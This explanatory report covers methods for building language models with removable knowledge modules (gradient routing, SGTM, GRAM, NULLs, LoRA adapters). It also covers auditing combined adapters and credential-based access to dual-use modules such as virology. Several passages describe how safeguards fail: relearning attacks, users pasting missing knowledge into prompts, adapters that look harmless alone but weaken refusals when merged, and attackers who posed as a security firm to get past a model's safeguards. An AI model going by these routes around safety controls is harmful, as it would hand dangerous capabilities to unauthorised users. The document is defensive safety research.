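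Even when only some of the text on a subject is labelled, training can concentrate what the model learns about that subject in the removable weights, an effect called absorption. The proposed explanation is that these weights also help the model predict similar unlabelled text. The model then makes smaller errors on that text, so the other weights have less to learn from it. If this is right, a developer could remove the model's knowledge of a subject without finding every document about it.

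To test this, Cloud and colleagues added neurons to a small model, trained it on children's stories, routed stories about forests and trees to the new neurons, and then deleted those neurons. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, routing made the model worse at predicting forest stories than filtering the labelled ones out of the training data did. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* reports that with half of the forest stories labelled, loss on forest stories rose by about 0.5 with routing and 0.3 with filtering. A third method, DEMix, failed unless all the forest stories were labelled.

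The deletion also made the model worse at all the other stories, and routing more text made the damage worse. When the labels were complete, filtering withstood retraining best. After adjusting for the general damage, gradient routing was no more resistant to retraining than RMU, one of the post-hoc methods that Deeb and Roger tested.

The damage was worse in a 0.7-billion-parameter model, where the researchers routed 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to a small group of neurons. Deleting the group raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The intended result, a larger increase on virology than on web text, appeared only after they had repaired the model with a little ordinary training and then retrained it on two virology documents. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on web text.

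Routing can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained a program to move around a small grid containing a diamond, which they wanted it to reach, and a ghost, which they wanted it to avoid. They could check which one it had reached in only some games, and used those games to train separate diamond and ghost parts. With the diamond part in control, the program headed for diamonds even where nobody could check. With checks on 5% of squares, it did about as well as other methods did with six times as many checks.

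### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025 Shilov and colleagues published a less disruptive version, selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves one attention head and 64 feed-forward neurons in each layer for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject runs through the whole model but updates only the reserved weights. On text labelled as harmless, the model runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so it learns to work without them. Unlabelled text uses and updates all the weights. Cloud and colleagues had blocked the learning signal partway through the network, which distorted the updates to weights that were still learning. SGTM avoids this by calculating every update as usual and then discarding the unwanted ones.

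Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaked into the general weights. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish and left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leak of 0.7% of the unlabelled tokens. For data filtering the leak is 100% by definition, since a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell steadily as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

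They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, this time without adding labelling errors. Articles on other subjects contain some biology, so labelling every article correctly still misses part of it. A weak filter dropped only the biology articles, and a strict filter also dropped those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model, but better at the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. In a relearning test, the SGTM model and the strictly filtered model both needed 350 training steps to regain the ordinary model's level in biology, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU. The SGTM model was also slightly weaker overall, equivalent to losing 5% or 6% of the training compute.

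### How GRAM works

SGTM gives a model one removable part, while GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) gives it several that can be switched on or off separately. Roland and colleagues at the company AE Studio developed GRAM in collaboration with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and announced it in July 2026.

GRAM adds extra neurons beside the ordinary feed-forward block in every layer, in one group for each specialist subject. In the version with 800 million parameters, the ordinary block has 6,400 neurons in each of 24 layers, and each subject gets another 640. The virology module consists of all the virology neurons in all the layers, with about 49 million parameters. The output of this part of a layer is

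output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

where h is the vector that enters, E₁ is the ordinary block, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With only virology switched on, for example, the output is the ordinary block's result plus the virology module's result. The ordinary block always runs.

During training, the label on each batch of text sets these switches and determines which weights are updated. "General weights" in the table means everything outside the modules, including the attention blocks.

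| Text in the batch | What runs | What the training updates |
|---|---|---|
| General | General weights, sometimes with one module picked at random | Everything that runs |
| Virology | General weights and the virology module | The virology module every time, the general weights only some of the time |
| No label | Everything | Everything |

A random module sometimes runs on general text so that the model handles that text equally well whichever modules are on later. The last row applies only to an experiment with missing labels.

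Virology text trains the general weights. About half of the virology batches updated them in the main experiment, as did about 30% of the specialist batches in the children's-stories experiment. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the general weights as temporarily frozen while the model learns from virology text. They can be frozen for every virology batch, but this gives a weaker model.

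After training, the operator removes the virology capability by setting that module's switch to 0 or deleting its weights from the file. Neither step requires further training.

### What the compute ratio measures

Roland and colleagues score their models by how well they predict text, and they convert the loss into a compute ratio. They compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the text:

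compute ratio = (baseline training steps needed to reach this model's loss) ÷ (steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss)

Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers is 2.30 after 60,000 steps and 2.20 at the end. If a model with its virology module deleted has a loss of 2.30 on those papers, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6, because it predicts them as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through training. A developer wants a ratio of about 1 for the subjects she keeps and a low ratio for the subjects she removes.

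Small differences in loss can produce large differences in this ratio, because a model's loss falls more and more slowly as training goes on. The researchers fit the baseline's loss after s steps with the curve

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

and use it to convert losses into steps. With an α of 0.1 and an s₀ of 0, for instance, a loss only 5% above the baseline's gives a ratio of 0.61.

The ratio for a removed subject is rarely close to 0, because much of what helps a model predict a virology paper, for example, is ordinary English and general science, which it learns from other text. The useful comparison is therefore with a filtered model.

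### Children's stories and scientific papers

The smallest experiment used 2 million computer-written children's stories sorted into 48 topics. Roland and colleagues trained a 26-million-parameter model with a separate module for each of four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one with none of the four topics and four with just one of them each. They then briefly fine-tuned every model on the removed topics to see how much of the capability returned.

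| Method | General topics | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt (post-hoc unlearning) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM came within 0.02 of filtering in every column. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to make its predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible, lost nearly all its effect after relearning. DEMix scored low on removed topics only because it scored low on everything. LoRA did worse on general topics, so its low scores on removed topics may also partly reflect a weaker model.

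The researchers gave the models a story opening in which a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside. With the alien module on, GRAM's continuation had a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, the story still made sense, but it had tiny silver robots working in the fields instead.

Further runs on the stories show why Roland and colleagues let specialist text update the general weights some of the time. When it never did, the ratio was 0.88 for kept topics and 0.69 for removed ones. When it always did, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89, and relearning brought the removed topics back to 0.97. Letting specialist text update the general weights therefore makes the model better but removal less clean. In another series of runs, the researchers raised the number of modules from 4 to 20, and kept topics stayed near 0.9 while removed topics stayed between about 0.65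 and 0.74.

The main experiment was closer to real use. It trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a company's private code, much like the insurance company's language. The general text included papers from other fields in the same format, so that the model couldn't improve on the specialist papers just by learning that format.

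GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering on general text, on the subjects that were kept and on the subjects that were removed. Filtering needed a separate training run for each of the five versions of the model, while GRAM produced all five from one run with a fifth of the total compute.

To test relearning, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, roughly 1.3% of the data the module had trained on. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, whereas MaxEnt's effect mostly disappeared. The researchers describe this as a test against a limited attacker.

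They also compared the model's predictions word by word with a module on and off. In a sentence on nuclear physics, deleting the module worsened predictions of words such as "fission" and "scission" but hardly affected those of ordinary words. A module can also be partly on. As the researchers raised the virology module's weight from 0 to 1, the ratio for virology rose steadily to 0.98, while the ratio for general text stayed about the same.

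### LoRA adapters did about as well

In the main experiment, a simpler method performed about as well as GRAM on every measure. The researchers pretrained a model on the general text only, froze it, and trained one LoRA adapter for each specialist subject on a mixture of that subject's text and general text. Deleting an adapter removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and relearning recovered no more of the subject than it did after filtering. Training took the same amount of compute as GRAM.

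This result is encouraging because developers already have tools for training, storing and switching LoRA adapters. But deleting an adapter removes knowledge of its subject only because the base model was never trained on the specialist text.

The form of the removable part seems to matter little. In tests on 100-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and, conversely, replaced the LoRA adapters with small feed-forward blocks. The results depended on the training method and hardly at all on the type of module.

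The LoRA adapters in the main experiment had an unusually high rank of about 128 because the researchers gave them as many parameters as GRAM's modules. The researchers point out that the test suited LoRA, since each adapter trained only briefly on a small amount of text. With more specialist text or longer training, LoRA might do worse than GRAM. GRAM had an advantage in two other tests, one with several modules on at once and one with missing labels.

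### What happens when labels are missing

To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of all the training text, using models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, so their general weights learned virology, cybersecurity and the other subjects from it. GRAM ran and updated all its modules on the unlabelled text.

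With every module deleted, GRAM's compute ratio for the specialist subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Lower is better on these subjects. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99. The large gain in removal matters because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

Absorption would explain this, and there is some direct evidence that it happens. Shilov and colleagues ran unlabeled Spanish text through their trained bilingual model and measured how strongly it would change each group of weights, relative to their size. The text would change the reserved weights much more than the general ones. But Roland and colleagues did not test this explanation in GRAM, and to get good results they had to shrink the ordinary block by 5% and make each module an eighth as large as in the main experiment.

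Their labels were also missing at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss certain kinds of text, such as hazardous biology in an unusual style or language. A module that has never learned from similar text may not absorb it. Roland and colleagues list such label errors as an open question in the post that accompanied their paper.

### Does it work in larger models?

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training text in proportion. At each size they kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of data filtering at every size. For all three methods, as the models grew, the compute ratio for removed subjects fell and relearning restored less of what had been removed.

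They suggest that a small model mostly learns general language, which it can pick up from any text, while a large one also learns details that appear only in the specialist papers. Removing those papers therefore takes away more of what a large model would have learned. If the trend continues, removal would work better in the biggest models, where it matters most.

There are several reasons for caution. The compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size, but a developer worried about what someone could do with a model needs to know its absolute ability, and larger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. The relearning test used the same half a million tokens at every size, which was a smaller share of the larger models' training data. The researchers also trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters.

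GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was higher than the trend predicted, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in their software. In smaller models, the software had combined updates from several batches in a way that let general text dilute what the modules learned. They had compensated by showing the model specialist text three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters, they fixed the dilution but kept the extra specialist text. In a separate test at 200 million parameters, the fix alone raised the ratio for kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio for removed subjects almost unchanged. An implementation detail had a large effect, which suggests that another team might need some time to get the method working.

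### A switch for each of six million articles

A separate module for each subject is practical for four or 20 subjects, but not for a developer who may have to remove any one of millions of documents, for instance after a copyright complaint. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, June 2026) describes a type of model designed for that case, called NULLs.

Each feed-forward block in a NULLs model has some shared neurons that always run and a large pool of others. Each source, such as an article, gets a fixed selection from the pool, picked by a random-number generator seeded with the article's title. The selection is a mask, a list of ones and zeros that multiplies the neurons' outputs. The main experiment had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000, of which each article used 100. Two articles would therefore have only one or two pool neurons in common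 on average, but each pool neuron would be used by about 75,000 of the 6 million articles.

NULLs lets every article update the shared neurons, whereas GRAM blocks some of those updates. Ghosal and colleagues rely on competition between the shared neurons and the neurons selected for each article. When a fact appears in only one article, updates from the other articles interfere with it in the shared neurons. The neurons selected for that article meet far less interference, so they learn the fact sooner, which leaves little error to drive the shared neurons to learn it too. Facts that appear in many articles still collect in the shared neurons.

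The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and compared it with one retrained without the target articles. To switch an article off, they ran the model with the selection belonging to the most similar other article. The model then lost the facts that the retrained model lacked, but kept facts that other articles contained or that the retrained model could work out. Two methods that remove knowledge after training damaged related facts about as fast as they removed the target ones. On four standard tests of general ability, NULLs averaged 0.560 and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 0.555, a difference within the margin of error.

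In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With that source switched off, the model relearned the books at about the same rate as a model that had never been trained on them. Fine-tuning reversed post-hoc unlearning within 10 steps.

These tests left all the weights in place, so anyone with a full copy of the model and the rule for making the selections could switch a source back on. The developer could set an article's neurons to zero permanently, but that would also remove a little of what the model learned from every other article that uses them. NULLs also preserves widely shared knowledge by design, so removing virology papers one at a time would leave most of virology in the shared neurons. A developer who wanted to remove virology would have to treat the whole subject as one source before training, since Ghosal and colleagues have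 no solution yet for removal requests that don't match a source chosen at the start.

By contrast, FlexOlmo, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a separate expert for each data source and merges the experts afterwards, so removing a source means leaving out its expert. Ghosal and colleagues object that the model grows with every source and that each expert can't learn from the other sources. The added size would be small for four subjects but impossibly large for six million articles. GRAM lies between the two designs because its subjects have separate modules but share general weights that learn a little from all of them.

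### Can dangerous knowledge be separated at all?

All these methods assume that the developer can tell which text teaches the dangerous capability. Cloud and colleagues note that much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. A filter that removes only weapons text may leave a model able to work out the rest, while one broad enough to prevent that would make the model useless for biology. They argue that routing could pick out a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, and so may lose less useful knowledge for the same amount of safety, but they don't claim that it avoids the conflict between safety and usefulness.

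The Wikipedia experiment shows this conflict on a small scale. Dropping only the biology articles made the model slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment, even though other articles filled the saved training time. SGTM improved the trade-off but did not remove it. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible for some capabilities, whatever the method, and Anthropic calls this the deeper open problem.

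Prediction scores can't settle how serious the problem is. A compute ratio of 0.6 for virology doesn't show whether the model could help someone grow a virus. Roland and colleagues reply that loss strongly predicts performance on real tasks, though they concede that it may be an incomplete measure. Shilov and colleagues say that their models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge to be informative. They did check that the higher loss on biology was spread over many words and didn't come from a few extreme failures. That makes it more likely that the model lost real knowledge, but the check still measured only how well the model predicts text.

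The modules also haven't been through the training that commercial models get after pretraining, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and reward it for good answers. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. The further training might well include questions about virology, and a developer would have to route those too, or the general weights could learn from them.

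No one has reported a run at the scale of the leading commercial models. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that GRAM would complicate training in ways developers may prefer to avoid. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. One commenter on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* predicted that leading companies would choose filtering because routing reduces general performance. GRAM's results weaken that objection, since its score on general text stayed near the baseline's, but a loss too small to matter in a research model could still matter in a commercial one.

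### What if the user supplies the missing knowledge?

Someone could paste virology textbooks and papers into the prompt of a model that lacks virology knowledge and ask it to reason from them. Shilov and colleagues cite work showing that models trained on filtered data are vulnerable to this, and they expect the same of models trained with SGTM. They recommend using removal as one layer of defence among several.

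The objection grows stronger as models get better at reasoning and at learning from long prompts. On the forum LessWrong, where Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues also posted their work, someone asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could rediscover whatever they lacked. The reply was that the question applies equally to data filtering, and that both methods would still help. A company that runs the model on its own servers can monitor prompts and intervene when a user fills them with virology material. The user also has to find that material and pay for the model to read it, perhaps millions of tokens at a time.

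That is a good answer for a model that people can reach only through a company's service, but a weaker one for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody monitors the prompts. With removal, the attacker still has to supply the knowledge, which could stop someone who doesn't know what to look for. Removal would do much less against a trained biologist who already has the papers and needs a capable assistant to reason about them.

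## Do checks on single modules hold when modules are combined?

A research hospital might want a model with a virology module and a coding module both switched on. An auditor may have approved each module after comparing the model with and without it, but neither comparison had the other module switched on.

### Why two adapters can interfere

When an operator attaches two LoRA adapters to the same weight matrix, the model in effect uses

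W = W₀ + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

For a given input vector, this one matrix outputs the base model's result plus each adapter's contribution, whether the operator attaches the adapters separately or merges both into W₀.

Later steps in the model don't preserve this sum. Suppose a neuron in the next feed-forward block stays at zero until its input exceeds 1. If each of two adapters raises that input by 0.6 from 0, neither activates the neuron alone, but together they raise the input to 1.2 and activate it. An auditor who tested the adapters one at a time would not see that neuron's effect on the answer.

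Each adapter also changes the vectors that the other receives. The second adapter learned to respond to vectors from the base model alone, but when the first adapter is on, different vectors reach the later layers. The second adapter may respond to these too strongly, too weakly or not at all.

Some methods train links between one adapter's matrices and another's instead of only adding the adapters together. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) points out that the choice between equivalent pairs of B and A can then matter, although it makes no difference to an adapter that runs alone. Two files that an auditor would rightly treat as the same adapter could therefore behave differently in combination.

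### How many combinations are there?

If an operator can switch each of n modules on or off, the system has 2ⁿ configurations, including the one with everything off.

| Modules | Pairs | Groups of three | All configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |

If each test took an hour, testing every pair among 20 modules would take about eight days, and testing every configuration would take 120 years. If each module could also run at half strength, the number of configurations would rise to about 3.5 billion.

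### Combining GRAM's modules

Roland and colleagues count the sixteen configurations of their four modules as an advantage over data filtering. To test whether the modules work together, they ran GRAM with only the virology module on and then with all four on. The model predicted virology papers equally well both times. In contrast, adding all four LoRA adapters together made the model worse in every category.

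GRAM's result surprised Roland and colleagues, because the model had never trained with all four modules on, and they have no clear explanation for GRAM's advantage. It may be partly because GRAM sometimes switches on a random module while the model trains on general text. When they left this step out of the children's-stories experiment, the compute ratio for general text was 0.98 with every module off and 0.87 with one on. With a moderate amount of this switching, both ratios were about 0.93. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the LoRA adapters also trained partly on general text, and neither method trained with two modules on at once.

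The comparison measured only how well the models predict text. It shows that GRAM's modules keep their abilities when they run together. It could not test whether refusals also hold, because these models had not been trained to refuse. It also does not show whether virology and cybersecurity modules together would let a user do something that neither allows alone.

### Adding up public adapters

Public adapters are a harder test, because their makers never planned for them to work together. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, merged four of them, for mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine, into Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. All four had passed two basic checks: the settings file listed the right base model, and the weight change was not close to zero. With all four at full strength, the model's accuracy on school mathematics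 problems fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and its success rate on short programming tasks fell from 62.8% to 44.5%.

The merged model's loss in mathematics probably comes from the adapters' separate effects rather than from any interaction between them. On their own, the mathematics, general and programming adapters lowered the score by 4.7, 5.3 and 2.2 points, and the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. Together these changes make a loss of 10.6 points, almost exactly what the merged model lost. An auditor could have predicted this by testing every adapter on school mathematics, but would have missed most of the loss by testing each adapter only on its own subject. For programming, the researchers give a separate figure only for the programming adapter, which accounts for 3 of the 18 points lost. The rest could come from the other three adapters or from interference between adapters.

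Halving the strength of all four adapters brought mathematics back to 70.5% and programming to 56.1%. This sacrificed little performance, partly because the adapters had barely improved the model in the first place. However, the operator is then running the adapters at half the strength an auditor would normally have tested.

Interference may matter less when software chooses the adapters for each input. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a method that does this and gives almost no weight to adapters unrelated to the input. It reports that destructive interference was not a dominant effect. But the combination changes from prompt to prompt, so an auditor has no fixed list of configurations to test.

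### Does merging affect safety?

*Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports that adapters which appear harmless when tested separately can make a model unsafe when an operator combines them. Merging can also damage safety behaviour unintentionally.

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) used four standard methods to merge two full fine-tunes of a small Gemma 3 model, both meant to make it safer. One fine-tune graded how harmful medical requests were on a four-level scale and got 77.0% right. The other refused 88.0% of jailbreaks, which are requests written to get round a model's safeguards. The four merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the jailbreaks, so an auditor who checked only refusals would have approved them all. But they graded at most 12.9% of the medical requests correctly, which is worse than guessing.

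Comparing the directions of the two weight changes would not have revealed the problem in advance either. Their cosine similarity was 0.011, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. The change from refusal training was four to five times as large as the other in every layer, and Choudhary and colleagues think it overwhelmed the smaller one. When they retrained the refusal model on far fewer examples, to match the grading model, the best merged model still graded only 20.0% of requests correctly and refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. Plain averaging also halves both changes, which may explain some of the loss.

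The researchers then searched each model for the attention heads (parallel units inside an attention block) that it needed for its task. Every merged model relied on four to eight heads that neither original had needed. The search can find more than one valid set of heads for the same model, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, the result suggests that an auditor who had studied the inner workings of both originals could look in the wrong places in the merged model.

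Whether a merge weakens refusals also depends on the base model. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merged models from three base models, two fine-tunes, four merging methods and five merging strengths. Adding a harmless mathematics fine-tune to a Llama or Qwen model did not increase the number of harmful requests it complied with from a fixed list, but adding one to a Mistral model did. Results on the fixed list were also a poor guide to how well the merged models would resist attacks that adapt to the model. Among models that did equally well on the list, some resisted these attacks and others did not. Often the base model already had the weakness.

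Several defences are applied when modules are merged. Ma and colleagues estimate which directions in the weights matter for refusals and remove them from each fine-tune before adding it. For a fine-tune that had removed a model's refusals, this restored the merged Llama and Qwen models to about the base model's level of safety and barely changed their mathematics scores. It failed on another fine-tune that had weakened refusals in a different way.

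*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) instead removes the parts of a safety adapter that would interfere with the customer's adapter, then merges the two. This method had a harmfulness score of 8.4, compared with 18.0 for SafeLoRA, an earlier defence that *SafeMERGE* (2025) also uses for comparison. Accuracy on the customer's task was 77.5% with the new method and 63.3% with SafeLoRA. Some general-purpose merging methods had slightly lower harmfulness scores but also lower accuracy. Changing the merging method can therefore change the system's safety even if every adapter stays the same, so an audit should record which method the operator used.

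### Why an audit applies to one version of the base model

Further training of the base model can change both the internal vectors that an adapter receives and how later layers process what it adds. The unchanged adapter file still loads without an error if the matrices have the same dimensions, but the adapter may no longer behave as it did in the audit.

*ReLoRA* (2026), which shares its name with the older method of repeated merging, tested an old adapter on updated versions of a Llama 3.1 model, each made by continuing its pretraining on a different dataset. The adapter worked less well on every version, by an amount that depended on the kind of update. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) notes that developers who replace the base model entirely usually retrain the adapter or discard it. *Heirloom* (2026) describes phone adapters that a vendor trains on public data and each phone then fine-tunes on its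 owner's history. An audit of the vendor's adapter would not cover those personal versions, even before the base model changed.

Aharon and colleagues found an adapter whose public page listed it for Llama 3.1, although its settings file named Llama 3. Adding it to their four merged adapters lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 61.5% to 38.1%. A quick comparison of next-word predictions on ten short prompts had shown nothing unusual. The researchers blame the wrong base model, but they did not include a run on Llama 3 to compare. The adapter's weight change was nearly three times the largest of the other four, so it might have caused some of this drop on Llama 3 too.

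Mismatches like this are easy to come across. Of 80 public adapters that Aharon and colleagues sampled from search results for two base models, only 6 passed both of their checks. Most of the other 74 were built for a different base model or version, and many of those may work well with it. The failure rate therefore shows how often a careless user would pick an unsuitable adapter, not how many adapters were defective.

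After a base update, a retest should start with the new base model alone, because Ma and colleagues' results show that a weakness can come from the base model. If a module is meant to withhold a capability, the auditor also has to check that the new base model hasn't acquired that capability. For instance, the insurance company's customers might gain access to its private language through the base model if the new training text included some of the company's code.

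The auditor should then repeat the with-and-without comparison for each module, testing both the module's own subject and abilities the module should not affect. She should also run new tests on permitted combinations to check whether the model refuses harmful requests, including under adaptive attacks, and still answers harmless ones. She can keep her records of who made each module and what data they used. A weight-based backdoor detector needs recalibrating, since Lelle's cutoffs did not transfer to other base models.

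### Making the problem smaller

An operator can reduce the number of configurations by limiting which modules run together. With 20 modules and at most two on at once, there are 211 configurations instead of more than a million. A company can enforce such a limit on its own servers, but people who download the modules can combine them however they like.

If the operator offers only a few fixed products, an auditor can examine each one as customers will receive it, with the final module strengths, merging method and rounding. She can also switch off one module at a time in the assembled system. For 20 modules this takes 20 extra comparisons, and it shows which modules a bad behaviour depends on, unless two of them can each produce it alone. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) recommends reporting the worst result across tasks as well as the average,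 because a good average can hide the loss of a safety behaviour. It also advises developers to treat safety tasks as protected and to leave deployment decisions to a person.

If many combinations must stay available, the auditor can test a random sample of them. Suppose there are 20 modules, and each has a 50% chance of being on in any test. Each pair is on together in about a quarter of configurations, so 40 random configurations would almost certainly include all 190 pairs at least once. Sampling is much worse at finding failures that need many modules. If a failure required ten particular modules, only one configuration in 1,024 would have all of them on, and 300 random tests would miss it about three times in four. If all 300 passed, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of configurations fail the same test, but 1% of the roughly one million possible configurations is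 more than 10,000.

Thorough tests take more work, so an auditor may want to run them on a smaller sample of models. Ma and colleagues ran the fixed list of harmful requests on all 120 merged models but used their main adaptive attack on only 21 models, including the three unmerged ones. The smaller sample should include some models that looked safe on the fixed list, because some of those models failed under attack.

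## Can a module be withheld from some users and given to others?

The hospital that wants virology and coding modules might be one of a company's million customers. To keep virology from the others, the company could run the model without the virology module for their requests. Or it could run the full model for everyone and block answers about virology unless the request comes from the hospital.

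### Leaving a module out or blocking its answers

The two arrangements look alike to an ordinary user, because a question about culturing a virus gets no useful answer either way. They differ when someone gets past the defence. Refusal training and classifiers (separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs) leave the model's knowledge in place, as Anthropic notes, so a user who gets around them reaches a model with as much knowledge of virology as the hospital's. If the company has left the module out, the same trick gives the user only the knowledge that the rest of the model contains. The user would then have to put the missing knowledge in the prompt, or obtain the weights and train it back in.

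Withholding a module helps only if the module taught the model the capability, as the insurance company's adapter did. If an adapter only brings out an ability the model already has, withholding the adapter protects little better than a refusal does.

Blocking also has advantages over withholding a module. It works on abilities spread through a model's fixed components. A developer can train a new classifier in days or weeks, but has to decide before pretraining starts what goes into a reserved module.

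### How a server picks modules for each request

A server can hold one copy of the base model in memory along with many adapters. When a request arrives, the software looks up which modules the account may use and attaches the right adapter to that request only. If a batch contains requests from an insurance programmer, an insurance customer and a virologist, the server multiplies all three input vectors by W₀ in one operation at each adapted matrix. It then adds the language adapter's contribution to the programmer's result and the virology adapter's to the virologist's, and nothing to the customer's. An operator who had merged the adapters into the base model would need a complete copy of the model for each group. A server could handle GRAM's modules similarly by setting each module's switch to 1 or 0 for every request.

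The operator should check permissions on its own computers, after identifying the account and before choosing the adapter. If the server accepted a module's name from the request without this check, anyone who guessed the name could use the module. Servers also often store the internal vectors they calculate for a text and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. Vectors calculated with the virology module on could carry some of its effect into another user's answer, so the operator has to store them separately and check permissions before reusing them.

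If the check approves the wrong person, they get the module at full strength and don't need to disguise their questions. VKTR published a report that an unauthorized group gained access to the model it calls Anthropic's most dangerous, days after launch. If the check can't run, perhaps because the account database is down, the cautious choice is to use the base model alone. The hospital might lose its module for an hour, but no unauthorized user would gain access to it. For an adapter that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, the cautious choice is to load it anyway, since the model is less safe without it.

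| What goes wrong | If the company blocks the answers | If the company leaves the module out |
|---|---|---|
| A user tricks the model or the classifier | The full capability, for whatever requests the trick covers | Only what the rest of the model knows |
| A user borrows or steals an approved account | The full capability | The full capability |
| A thief copies the server's files | The full capability | The full capability if the module's file is among them, otherwise the base model |

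### Matching credentials to categories of knowledge

A permission check needs a rule about who may use what. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) opens with a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants to build a virus that escapes the immune system. A safety system that checks only the text must answer both people or refuse both. Attackers can exploit this by breaking an obviously harmful request into several innocent-looking ones.

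Users can describe their purpose in the chat, but they can also lie. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) describes an attack, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, on about 30 organizations. The hackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing authorized tests.

Wybitul therefore wants to check credentials outside the chat. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, each with its own check. In the biology example, anyone may ask about the basics, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Identity checks cost less than $2 per user and would mainly deter misuse and leave a record for investigators. The certificates would show that a user can handle dangerous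 material responsibly.

The system also has to recognize which category an answer belongs to, and Wybitul considers three ways to do this. The first is to train a separate model for each level of access, which Wybitul calls robust but impractical because it could take dozens of models. GRAM weakens that objection, since one training run produces all the versions. The second is to check the answers with an external classifier, as existing safety filters do. Such classifiers are often less capable than the model they monitor, because a more capable one would cause delays, and attackers can exploit the gap.

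Wybitul's own idea is to put the detector inside the model. The model would switch on a small module whenever it needed knowledge of virology. A separate program would detect this, check the user's credentials and stop the answer if the user lacked them. An attacker who kept the module from switching on would avoid detection but would also lose the knowledge in it.

Nobody has tested this design, as Wybitul acknowledges. It also loses part of the benefit of leaving a module out, because every user's request runs on a model with the module loaded, and a fault in the lookup would release the knowledge. The trap for attackers works only if the module holds nearly everything the model knows about the subject, but in GRAM's best configurations the general weights also learned from some of the virology text.

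Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, one of Anthropic's classifier systems wrongly refused about 0.5%. Most users would never notice the check, but a microbiologist might face it every day. The share of queries affected would probably be larger for cybersecurity, because so many people use models to write and fix code. The system would also link real names to sensitive questions, which Wybitul lists as a surveillance and leak risk.

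### How Anthropic and OpenAI withhold capabilities now

In 2026 the leading developers began giving verified users more access than the public gets by changing the safeguards around their models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to use removable modules for this, and Anthropic says none of its production models use GRAM.

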